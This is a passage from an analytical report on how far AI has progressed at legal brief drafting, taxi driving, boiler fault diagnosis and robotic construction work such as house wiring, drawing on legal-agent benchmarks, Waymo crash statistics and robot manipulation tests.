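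These trials test students working with AI, so they can't establish level 1.

The closest evidence on AI working alone comes from long assignments modeled on law-firm work. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, released a large set of these in May. Each has an instruction, a client's files and a document to produce, a structure meant to mirror how large firms assign work (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark*). In one example, the AI agent reviews the contracts of a software company being sold for $458 million and writes a memo for the deal team and the board (LawSites, 2026, *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB*). Harvey planted nine legal issues in the files, and the checklist has 57 items.

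The agent must satisfy all of the items to pass. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), the leading model on November 19, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the items but passed only 27.08% of the assignments. If a model meets each of *k* items with probability *p*, and its misses are independent, then it passes with probability

$$P = p^{k}$$

Harvey's assignments average about 50 items, so a model that passed each item independently 96.3% of the time would pass about 15% of assignments. The real pass rate is higher because misses are concentrated in the harder assignments. Passing 90% of assignments this long would take a success rate of about 99.8% per item. A low pass rate here can therefore mean that a model usually makes one or two mistakes in a long document. Some of those mistakes may be minor, since the items include formatting. Neither this leaderboard nor the next gives a score for human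 lawyers.

Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses the same kind of assignment but also checks for invented content. A document that would mislead its reader on a substantive point gets no credit, no matter how many items it meets.

| Model | Items met | Serious inventions per assignment | Assignments passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
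| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Of the five systems, Muse Spark met the most checklist items but also invented by far the most material. A checklist records only whether a document includes the listed points, so a model can meet every item and still make false claims. Reuters' *OpenAI launches legal-focused AI platform, escalating race for law firm users* (2026) reported that the leader, Astra for Law, is part of a product line OpenAI launched in September for law firms and legal software companies.

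AI models grade both of these leaderboards, using checklists that lawyers wrote. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how lawyers themselves judge legal writing. They took 30 assignments from Harvey, about half of them litigation work, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels of quality by instructing it to be more or less thorough, precise and willing to take a position. Then 51 practicing lawyers judged the answers, sometimes scoring each one against a checklist and sometimes choosing the better of two.

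When choosing between two answers, the lawyers picked the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. With the checklists, they did so 54.2% of the time, barely better than chance, and took more than twice as long. Even in the direct comparisons, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers' choices only 66.2% of the time, and about two thirds of the preference for the better answers seems to be tied to their length. The differences in quality were artificial and perhaps small, so lawyers may agree more when comparing a very good brief with a very bad one.

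Lawyers agree more about legal research than about briefs. In Drozdov and colleagues' study of research, they agreed on 83.4% of checklist items, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.644 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The 66.2% agreement on briefs corresponds to a kappa of at most 0.32. This supports rating legal research as easier to verify than briefs.

A court's decision doesn't show whether a brief was good. Yang and colleagues point out that a strong brief can lose because the facts are bad, and a weak one can win because the law plainly favors its side.

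As of December 2026, AI has not clearly reached any level at drafting briefs. It writes competent legal documents and often meets more than 90% of an expert's requirements. But the trials tested people using AI rather than AI alone, the long assignments have no lawyers' scores for comparison, and a lawyer would have to correct most of the results, so AI does not yet reach level 2.

### Is there a judge of arguments?

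In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan suggests that AI lags in law because it doesn't get the quick, accurate feedback there that it gets in chess, though he says this is speculation.

Developers have started to use checklists to train AI models to make legal arguments. Harvey trained the open model Kimi K3 by reinforcement learning on about 1,750 legal assignments, each with an expert checklist. Another AI model graded every attempt. The reward rose with the share of checklist items met and the number of legal issues solved, with a bonus for a perfect score. After two months of training on about 150 processors, the model passed almost twice as many assignments outside its training set as it had before, a gain of 9 percentage points. It also improved on two tests built by other companies.

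This is the company's own account of its product, and the gains were uneven. The pass rate on contract work rose by only 2 points. On a set of hard professional questions from another company, the share of criteria met rose from 36.0% to 36.8%, which is not statistically significant. A Stanford student project, *CS224R Final Writeup*, tried several training methods, including a checklist reward, on a much smaller model. Most failed to pass on the advantage of a specialized legal setup, which had raised the share of items met from about 40% to 69% without any training.

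Harvey's model also practiced far less than chess programs do. It learned from thousands of attempts, and a single attempt can take more than 1,000 steps, so practice is slow even when grading is quick.

Accuracy is the bigger difficulty. *SoK* (2026), a review of automatic graders of legal answers, found that several published tests report how often AI judges agree with one another but not how often they agree with people, and that some give no agreement figures at all. Tests that compare their judges with people find decent agreement on individual items. The AI judge in *LexRubric* (2026) agreed with legal experts on 79.36% of items, and the one that Drozdov and colleagues chose matched the majority of attorneys on 87.4%, slightly more often than attorneys matched one another.

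Yang and colleagues' results suggest that checklist items miss much of what lawyers mean by quality. Training on a checklist can teach a model to cover every issue and cite the right documents, the areas where Harvey reports gains. It gives much less guidance on which argument to lead with or which point to concede. Narayanan's claim holds up well for persuasion but badly for completeness. Even in persuasion, models made substantial progress through imitation, as the gains on persuasive letters in the 2025 trial show.

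The other reply is that law may not lag as much as people think. Its last place in the table by Mertens and colleagues rests on only 600 ratings. If we treat the five ratings of each example as one observation, law's true figure could be between about 41% and 59%, a range that includes the scores for computing, engineering and management. Law is probably below the overall average of 60%, but we can't say it comes last. The 700-word limit on answers also excluded anything as long as most briefs.

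This reply weakens the evidence for a lag but doesn't rule one out. Models still fail most of the long assignments in the 2026 tests, which don't depend on that table.

### The order within law

AI matched lawyers at finding legal authorities in 2025 but has not clearly matched them at drafting briefs. Routineness, data availability and verifiability all predicted this order, as did Frey and Osborne, who in 2013 rated paralegals far more automatable than lawyers. Sensorimotor demand ranks the two tasks equally, and only Erdil's variance rule predicted that briefs would come first. With two tasks, a random guess has a 50% chance of getting the order right, so a correct prediction is weak evidence by itself.

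Verifiability is the best of the three explanations because evidence within each task supports it. GPT-4 did better on the part of the bar exam with an answer key. Lawyers agree much more about whether a research answer contains a required point than about which of two documents is better. Training improved performance on the parts of legal work that a checklist can capture.

Data availability can also explain the order, since client files are privileged and published decisions aren't. But courts hold an enormous number of filed briefs, so examples of briefs are not scarce. Reliable information about which briefs were good is much harder to find. Routineness is the weakest explanation, because the hard part of both tasks is judging relevance, and AI has improved quickly at that without anyone writing down the rules.

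Test scores don't show when AI will argue in court, because American states allow only licensed lawyers to represent other people, and a high score doesn't give a program a license. In January 2023 the company DoNotPay planned to have an AI tell a defendant what to say in traffic court through an earpiece. It dropped the plan after its chief executive said that state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution. It was doubtful at the time that the AI could do this, and the company never tested it in court.

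But people may represent themselves, and some already file what a chatbot writes without a lawyer. Companies generally must appear through a lawyer, who signs each brief and is responsible for its contents, so level 3 for companies would require a change in the rules as well as a better model.

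## Driving, construction and repair

Alphabet's Waymo was selling driverless taxi rides in 2020, about five years before AI matched lawyers at finding legal authorities. If sensorimotor demand alone set the order in which AI masters tasks, legal research and diagnosis would have come before taxi driving. Electricians still wire new houses by hand. The third task here, diagnosing a boiler fault from a description, helps separate the difficulty of the trade from the difficulty of the manual work.

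### From a desert race to paid taxis

In 2004 the US Defense Department's research agency offered a million dollars for a car that could drive itself about 140 miles through the Mojave Desert. The best entry got a little over seven miles. Five cars finished a similar course the next year, and in 2007 six finished a course through a mock town with traffic. Google hired several of the engineers and in 2009 started its own project, which became Waymo. In October 2020 Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix.

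The service then grew slowly at first and very fast later. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions that met the standard for a police report in its first million miles without a driver. Weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Hong (2026), in Fortune's *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reported that weekly rides had passed 400,000 by February 2026 and that the company was operating in 15 American cities by late October. California's regulator recorded 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

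By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares their crashes with those of people driving in the same cities.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

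Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or a death, and Waymo had three. The gap is largest at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. It is much smaller for rear-end crashes (88 against 169). The counts include crashes regardless of fault, and a careful driver can't always avoid being hit from behind.

Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal law requires and anyone can download. The human benchmark comes from police records, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. It also adjusts the human injury figure upward, because about 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. Quartz (2026) points out two further limits, that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance and that catastrophic crashes are rare.

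Insurance claims are a useful cross-check because they don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, so newer vehicles explain very little of the difference.

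Deaths are harder to compare. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of American drivers, then 1.09 per 100 million miles. The calculation uses the same 3/*n* rule as the one for the Utah prescriptions. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week, so their total must have passed 275 million in the summer of 2026, but a single death would raise the required distance.

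Waymo's cars drive themselves, though some people doubt this because staff help them from a distance. Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That comes to 11,760 staff hours a week for 400,000 rides, or less than two minutes a ride. The agents advise the car but don't steer it, and only a team based in the United States can move a stopped vehicle, as the company explained in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Senator Markey's office considers the agents in the Philippines a safety and security risk, which is a reasonable worry about the service, but the agents answer occasional questions and don't check each trip.

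Driving a taxi therefore reached level 3 in one part of Phoenix in 2020 and in 15 cities by 2026. The evidence for level 1 came later because comparing crash rates takes millions of miles of driving. The first large comparison, over 7.1 million miles, appeared in 2024 and found 80% fewer injury crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). These studies compare the cars with average drivers, not professional taxi drivers.

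### Why driving came before other physical work

A driver controls only two numbers, steering and speed. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated homes, where the robot has 23 numbers to set at every moment. Three move its base forwards and sideways and turn it, four control the joints in its torso, and eight control each arm, which has seven joints and a gripper. With ten possible settings for each number, a car has 100 combinations and the robot has 10²³. Most of the robot's combinations are useless, and learning programs don't search them one by one, but there is clearly far more to learn than in driving.

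A car also touches only the road. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) argue that navigation is more forgiving than handling objects because the robot has no contact forces to manage and small position errors rarely matter. A robot can be 10 centimeters off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass.

Driving got a low rating for data availability because ordinary taxi work records almost none of what a learning program needs, namely what the driver could see and how the driver moved the wheel and pedals. Developers could easily collect this data once they wanted it, because anyone driving a car fitted with cameras produces it. Waymo's cars had covered about 20 million miles on public roads by January 2020. At 20 miles an hour, that is a million hours, while the largest robot data collections of 2026 contain tens of thousands. Driving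 is the best example so far of developers producing missing data themselves, which they did because the market was big enough to pay for it.

Simulation multiplied those miles. By 2019 Waymo had driven over ten billion simulated miles. A simulator has to reproduce what the cameras see and how other people move, but it can treat the car's own physics as known. Engineers could also find mistakes without waiting for accidents. Test cars carried safety drivers, and the log recorded each time one took the wheel, since the software might have made a mistake. The engineers could then replay that moment with a new version of the program.

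Driving may also have come first partly because companies spent more on it. Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million, and Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February. Nobody has spent anything like this on a robot electrician. But the companies chose a physical task with two controls and no objects to handle, which they had reason to think they could finish.

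### Diagnosing a boiler fault from a description

A heating engineer taking a customer's call has only words to go on, as a language model does. Exam results and studies of support staff suggest that models should handle such calls well, but neither tests the task itself.

In 2024 Jie Lu and colleagues had language models sit the exam that ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, sets for designers. GPT-4 scored between 74 and 78, better than about half of the human candidates. The exam covers the design of heating systems, so the result shows that the model knows how they work, but not that it can find a fault in one. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 support workers who solved customers' software problems by text chat. Those with an AI assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained the most. This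 work is very close to diagnosing a boiler from a description, though the faults were in software and a person made the final decision. The high score for written repair work in the MIT ratings also suggests that AI can help diagnose faults from a description.

A description of a fault limits how good a diagnosis can be, whoever makes it. Suppose a customer says the boiler lights and then cuts out after a few seconds. The cause might be a blocked drain pipe, low gas pressure, or a dirty sensor. Many boilers check for a flame by passing a tiny electric current through it, and shut off the gas if a dirty sensor fails to detect the flame. The probabilities below are invented.

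| Cause | Share of such calls | Chance of a gurgling noise | Share of calls with gurgling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked drain pipe | 50% | 80% | 89% |
| Dirty flame sensor | 30% | 10% | 7% |
| Low gas pressure | 20% | 10% | 4% |

With only the first description, the best possible guess is the drain pipe, which is right half the time however much the guesser knows. If the customer also hears gurgling, the same guess is right 89% of the time. Drain pipe problems with gurgling make up 40% of all calls (0.5 × 0.8), and calls with gurgling from any cause make up 45%, so the probability is 0.40 / 0.45 ≈ 0.89.

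Much of the skill is therefore in choosing the next question, as it was in Microsoft's simulated medical cases. A customer can answer many of these questions and can send a current model a photograph of the error code or a recording of the noise. For other evidence, an engineer has to visit to measure the gas pressure with a gauge, take the cover off to see the color of the flame, and feel whether a pipe is warm on one side of a valve and cold on the other. Often the quickest test is to clean or replace a part, which is itself repair work, and see whether the fault goes away.

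Machines can already do some visual inspection. Drones that survive collisions film the insides of industrial boilers, according to Rivière and Denain. People still have to take measurements and swap parts by hand.

AI has probably reached level 1 at this task, since models know the subject and do well at similar text-based diagnosis. The rating is an inference, but a direct test would be easy to run. A heating company could give the descriptions from a few hundred past calls to both models and its engineers, then score their answers against the fault the visiting engineer found. The test should include some models that are allowed to ask questions and some that are not. Level 3 would be risky even after a good result, because leaking gas and carbon monoxide can kill, and a customer who relies on a wrong answer may not call anyone.

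### How robots learn to use their hands

Most current robot systems are vision-language-action models, which Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, review in detail. Developers start with a model that has already learned about pictures and text from the web, then train it to produce movements. The trained model gives the probability of a sequence of movements:

$$\pi(A_t \mid I_t, \ell_t, q_t), \qquad A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$$

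Here *I* stands for the camera images at time *t*, ℓ for the instruction, such as "put the bread on the plate", *q* for the robot's joint positions, and *A* for a block of *H* movement commands. The model predicts a whole block at once so that it makes fewer separate predictions, because small mistakes add up. Each slightly wrong movement puts the robot in a position a little less like those in its training data, where its next prediction is likely to be worse.

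The examples come mainly from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely, often by moving a matching pair of arms, while a computer records the camera images and every command. This is slow and needs one operator for each robot. The open collections used in *UniWAM* (2026) total about 10,000 hours, roughly half of it robot recordings and half video of human hands. Kadam and Parsa list one collection that its developers describe only as "tens of thousands of hours" and two of about 20,000 hours, which is less time than a child who is awake for 16 hours a day has spent awake by age four.

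*A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) estimated that the text used to train large language models contained about 200,000 times as many tokens, the small units in which models process data, as a widely used pooled collection of robot data.

More robot data helps. LingBot-VLA's developers reported steady gains as they increased its training data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. But variety seems to matter more than quantity. When Physical Intelligence left recordings from static robots in many other homes out of the training data, the share of instructions that its π0.5 model followed fell from 86% to 66%.

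Developers have three main substitutes for teleoperation, and each has a gap where touch should be:

- Web pictures and text teach a robot what a cup is but not how hard to grip it, as *Physical AI* (2026) explains.
- Video of people shows how hands move but contains no commands that a robot could execute.
- Simulation is cheap, but *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) finds that it departs furthest from reality where objects press, rub and bend, because friction and deformation are hard to reproduce.

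Practice on real robots can fill part of the gap. In a method called RECAP, a robot tries a task, a second model estimates how much better or worse than expected each movement turned out, and training then favors the better movements. RECAP was tested on laundry folding, espresso making and box assembly. On the hardest of these, it more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failures. This is the same reinforcement learning described for programming, but each attempt takes minutes on an expensive machine instead of seconds on a server.

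Two results from autumn 2026 complicate the idea that robots mainly lack robot data. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general model with no pretrained motor skills, succeeded 22.5% of the time when controlling robots in a test called RoboDojo, while the best publicly available robot model managed about 19%. *RoboHarness* (2026) likewise tested agents with no robot training data on picking 100 objects, alongside models trained on about 1,700 to 17,000 hours of such data. Some of what a robot needs evidently carries over from text, pictures and code. But GPT-6 Astra did worse than the robot model on tasks that need precision, memory or many steps. Its general knowledge let it push a block into place, a task the robot models almost always failed, but it scored 0% on a task that one of them completed 90% of the time.

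### Success rates in unfamiliar places

Company videos show robots folding shirts and loading dishwashers in tidy rooms. Success rates depend heavily on how closely the test resembles the training, so the independent tests below better indicate how a robot would perform in a stranger's home. Two of the figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), as reported in eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) tested real robots, and *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested five general models without extra training.

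| Test | What the robot faced | Success |
|---|---|---|
| RLBench | Controlled tasks in a simulator | 89.4% |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | Whole household activities in a simulator | 12.4% |
| *VLA-REPLICA* | Unfamiliar versions of simple tasks, real robot | About 27% |
| RoboDojo | Mixed handling tasks | 22.5% |
| *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* | Everyday objects, some hidden or enclosed | Under 30% on every task |

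The BEHAVIOR score is the top team's and counts only activities the robot finished completely. In *VLA-REPLICA*, the robot put bread on a plate 73% of the time and folded a towel 47% of the time, but it never shook pepper the specified number of times. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, success fell below 20% when something covered the object and to zero when the object was inside a container. Models with quite different designs failed in the same ways, so the cause is more likely something they share, such as their training data, than any one design.

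Robots have had some success in real homes, however. Rivière and Denain reported in February 2026 that Physical Intelligence's robots folded T-shirts and shorts with 95% success and harder items such as jeans with 75%, and that one had folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. The robots are at least five times slower than a person. In April the company's π0.7 model folded T-shirts with a type of robot for which it had no laundry training data, succeeding 80% of the time according to The Decoder. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the same model could only partly load a sweet potato into an air fryer when told to do so, but did much better when a person talked it through the steps.

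Progress has also surprised experts. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson thought home robots were 15 years away when he published a set of household challenges for robots in September 2025, but robots completed many of the challenges within months. A forecast based on the 12% in the table could soon be out of date.

### Building sites and the wiring of a house

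Robots work on building sites, but each does only one step of one trade. The table lists five kinds that builders were using by 2025.

| Step | Example | What the machine does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the layout | Dusty Robotics' FieldPrinter | Prints the floor plan on bare concrete | Set it up, clear the floor, build the walls |
| Drilling | Hilti's Jaibot | Drills the ceiling holes within its reach | Drive it between positions by remote control, hang the pipes and cable trays |
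| Bricklaying | FBR's Hadrian X | Lays blocks from a truck with a long boom | Supply the blocks, build the foundation and roof, fit out the inside |
| Drywall | Canvas's finishing robot | Sprays and sands the joints between boards | Hang the boards, run the machine |
| Excavation | Built Robotics' excavator kit | Digs trenches inside a marked area | Set the area and depth, look after the site |

In 2018, the Hadrian X robot put up the walls of a three-bedroom house in under three days. That remains a fair picture of the field, in which a machine can finish one large, repetitive part of a house very quickly but people do the rest. In 2026, Rivière and Denain still described construction robots as mostly specialized machines for single steps, in a trade where the site changes every day.

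None of these five steps involves cable. An electrician wiring a house fixes boxes to the wooden frame, drills through joists, pulls cable through the holes without kinking it, strips the ends, pushes each wire into a terminal and tightens the screw. In February 2026 Epoch AI's reviewers judged that robots could do a much smaller task, plugging three kinds of cable into the inside of a desktop computer, only in a laboratory and with severe limits. In one experiment a robot inserted four types of connector with 100% success, but it took 27 seconds each time, and the connectors were rigid. *X2Real* (2026) tested four general robot models in simulation, and their rate of full success was often near zero on tasks such as plugging in a charger and driving a screw. The models usually did the early steps correctly and then failed at the final, precise one.

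Almost certainly, no robot has wired a house. It would have to succeed hundreds of times, in places it had never seen, at work the best general models rarely complete even once on a table. By the end of 2026, AI had not reached any level at wiring a new house.

The Chinese battery maker CATL offers the most encouraging evidence for robot electricians. Its humanoid robots push connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, and the company says they succeed 99% of the time at human speed. Although high for a laboratory, that rate would be poor for an electrician. If a house has 150 connections and a robot gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance that all 150 are right is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22%. Wiring is easy to check, so the robot could find many of its bad connections with a meter, but it would then need to open the box and redo them. CATL's battery packs also arrive at the same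 place in the same position all day, while an electrician's work differs from house to house.

### Which part of physical skill matters

A single rating of "medium" or "high" doesn't show how driving and wiring differ in sensorimotor demand. The ratings in this table are original to this report.

| Part | Driving a taxi | Wiring a new house |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | High: fast traffic at a distance, day and night | Medium: wood, boxes and cable within arm's reach |
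| Locomotion | Low: wheels on pavement | Medium: stairs, ladders, crawl spaces |
| Contact and force | Very low: only the tires touch anything | High: drilling, pulling, stripping, tightening |
| Variety of surroundings | High: new traffic every second, though on mapped streets | High: every frame is different |
| Cost of an error | Very high: deaths at speed | High: a fire or shock, but tests come before the power |

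Judging by perception or the consequences of error, AI should have mastered driving after wiring. Both tasks vary widely. Locomotion is easier in driving, but it doesn't seem to be what holds robots back, since humanoids now walk for hours in snow and outrun people on a track. Contact and force best separates the two tasks, because it is the only factor that makes wiring much harder than driving and on which robots are still clearly weak.

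Robots can do some work that involves physical contact, though. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks and stows items as varied as books and bags of candy in working warehouses, at close to human speed. Sorting Rivière and Denain's 14 tasks by how much handling they need and where it happens shows when contact becomes a problem.

| Kind of task | How far robots had got by February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Moving around without handling objects | In commercial use underwater; pilot services for delivering food and carrying people inside buildings |
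| Handling objects in a place designed for the robot | Warehouse picking in commercial use; parcel sorting works in the laboratory |
| Handling objects in homes | Laundry and tidying work in the laboratory; watering plants, kitchens and trash have severe limits; cooking is at an early stage |
| Fitting parts together precisely | Computer cables and small objects have severe limits; furniture is at an early stage |

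Robots can handle objects in fixed surroundings, and they can cope with varied surroundings if they don't have to touch anything. They struggle to handle objects in places that nobody has arranged for them. Wiring a house involves physical contact, varied surroundings and tight fits, and gallbladder surgery involves the same difficulties with soft tissue instead of cable.

This finer measure explains the results well partly because it was devised after them, so its value depends on how well it predicts new ones. It implies that machines will take over site work that involves little precise contact, such as digging, spraying and surveying, well before they pull cable, and that robots will wire walls in factories before they wire houses on site. In a factory, a wall panel lies flat and open on a table in a known position, and plug-together cables can replace most of the stripping and screwing.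 If builders switched to such panels, wiring could be automated years earlier, even without better robot hands.
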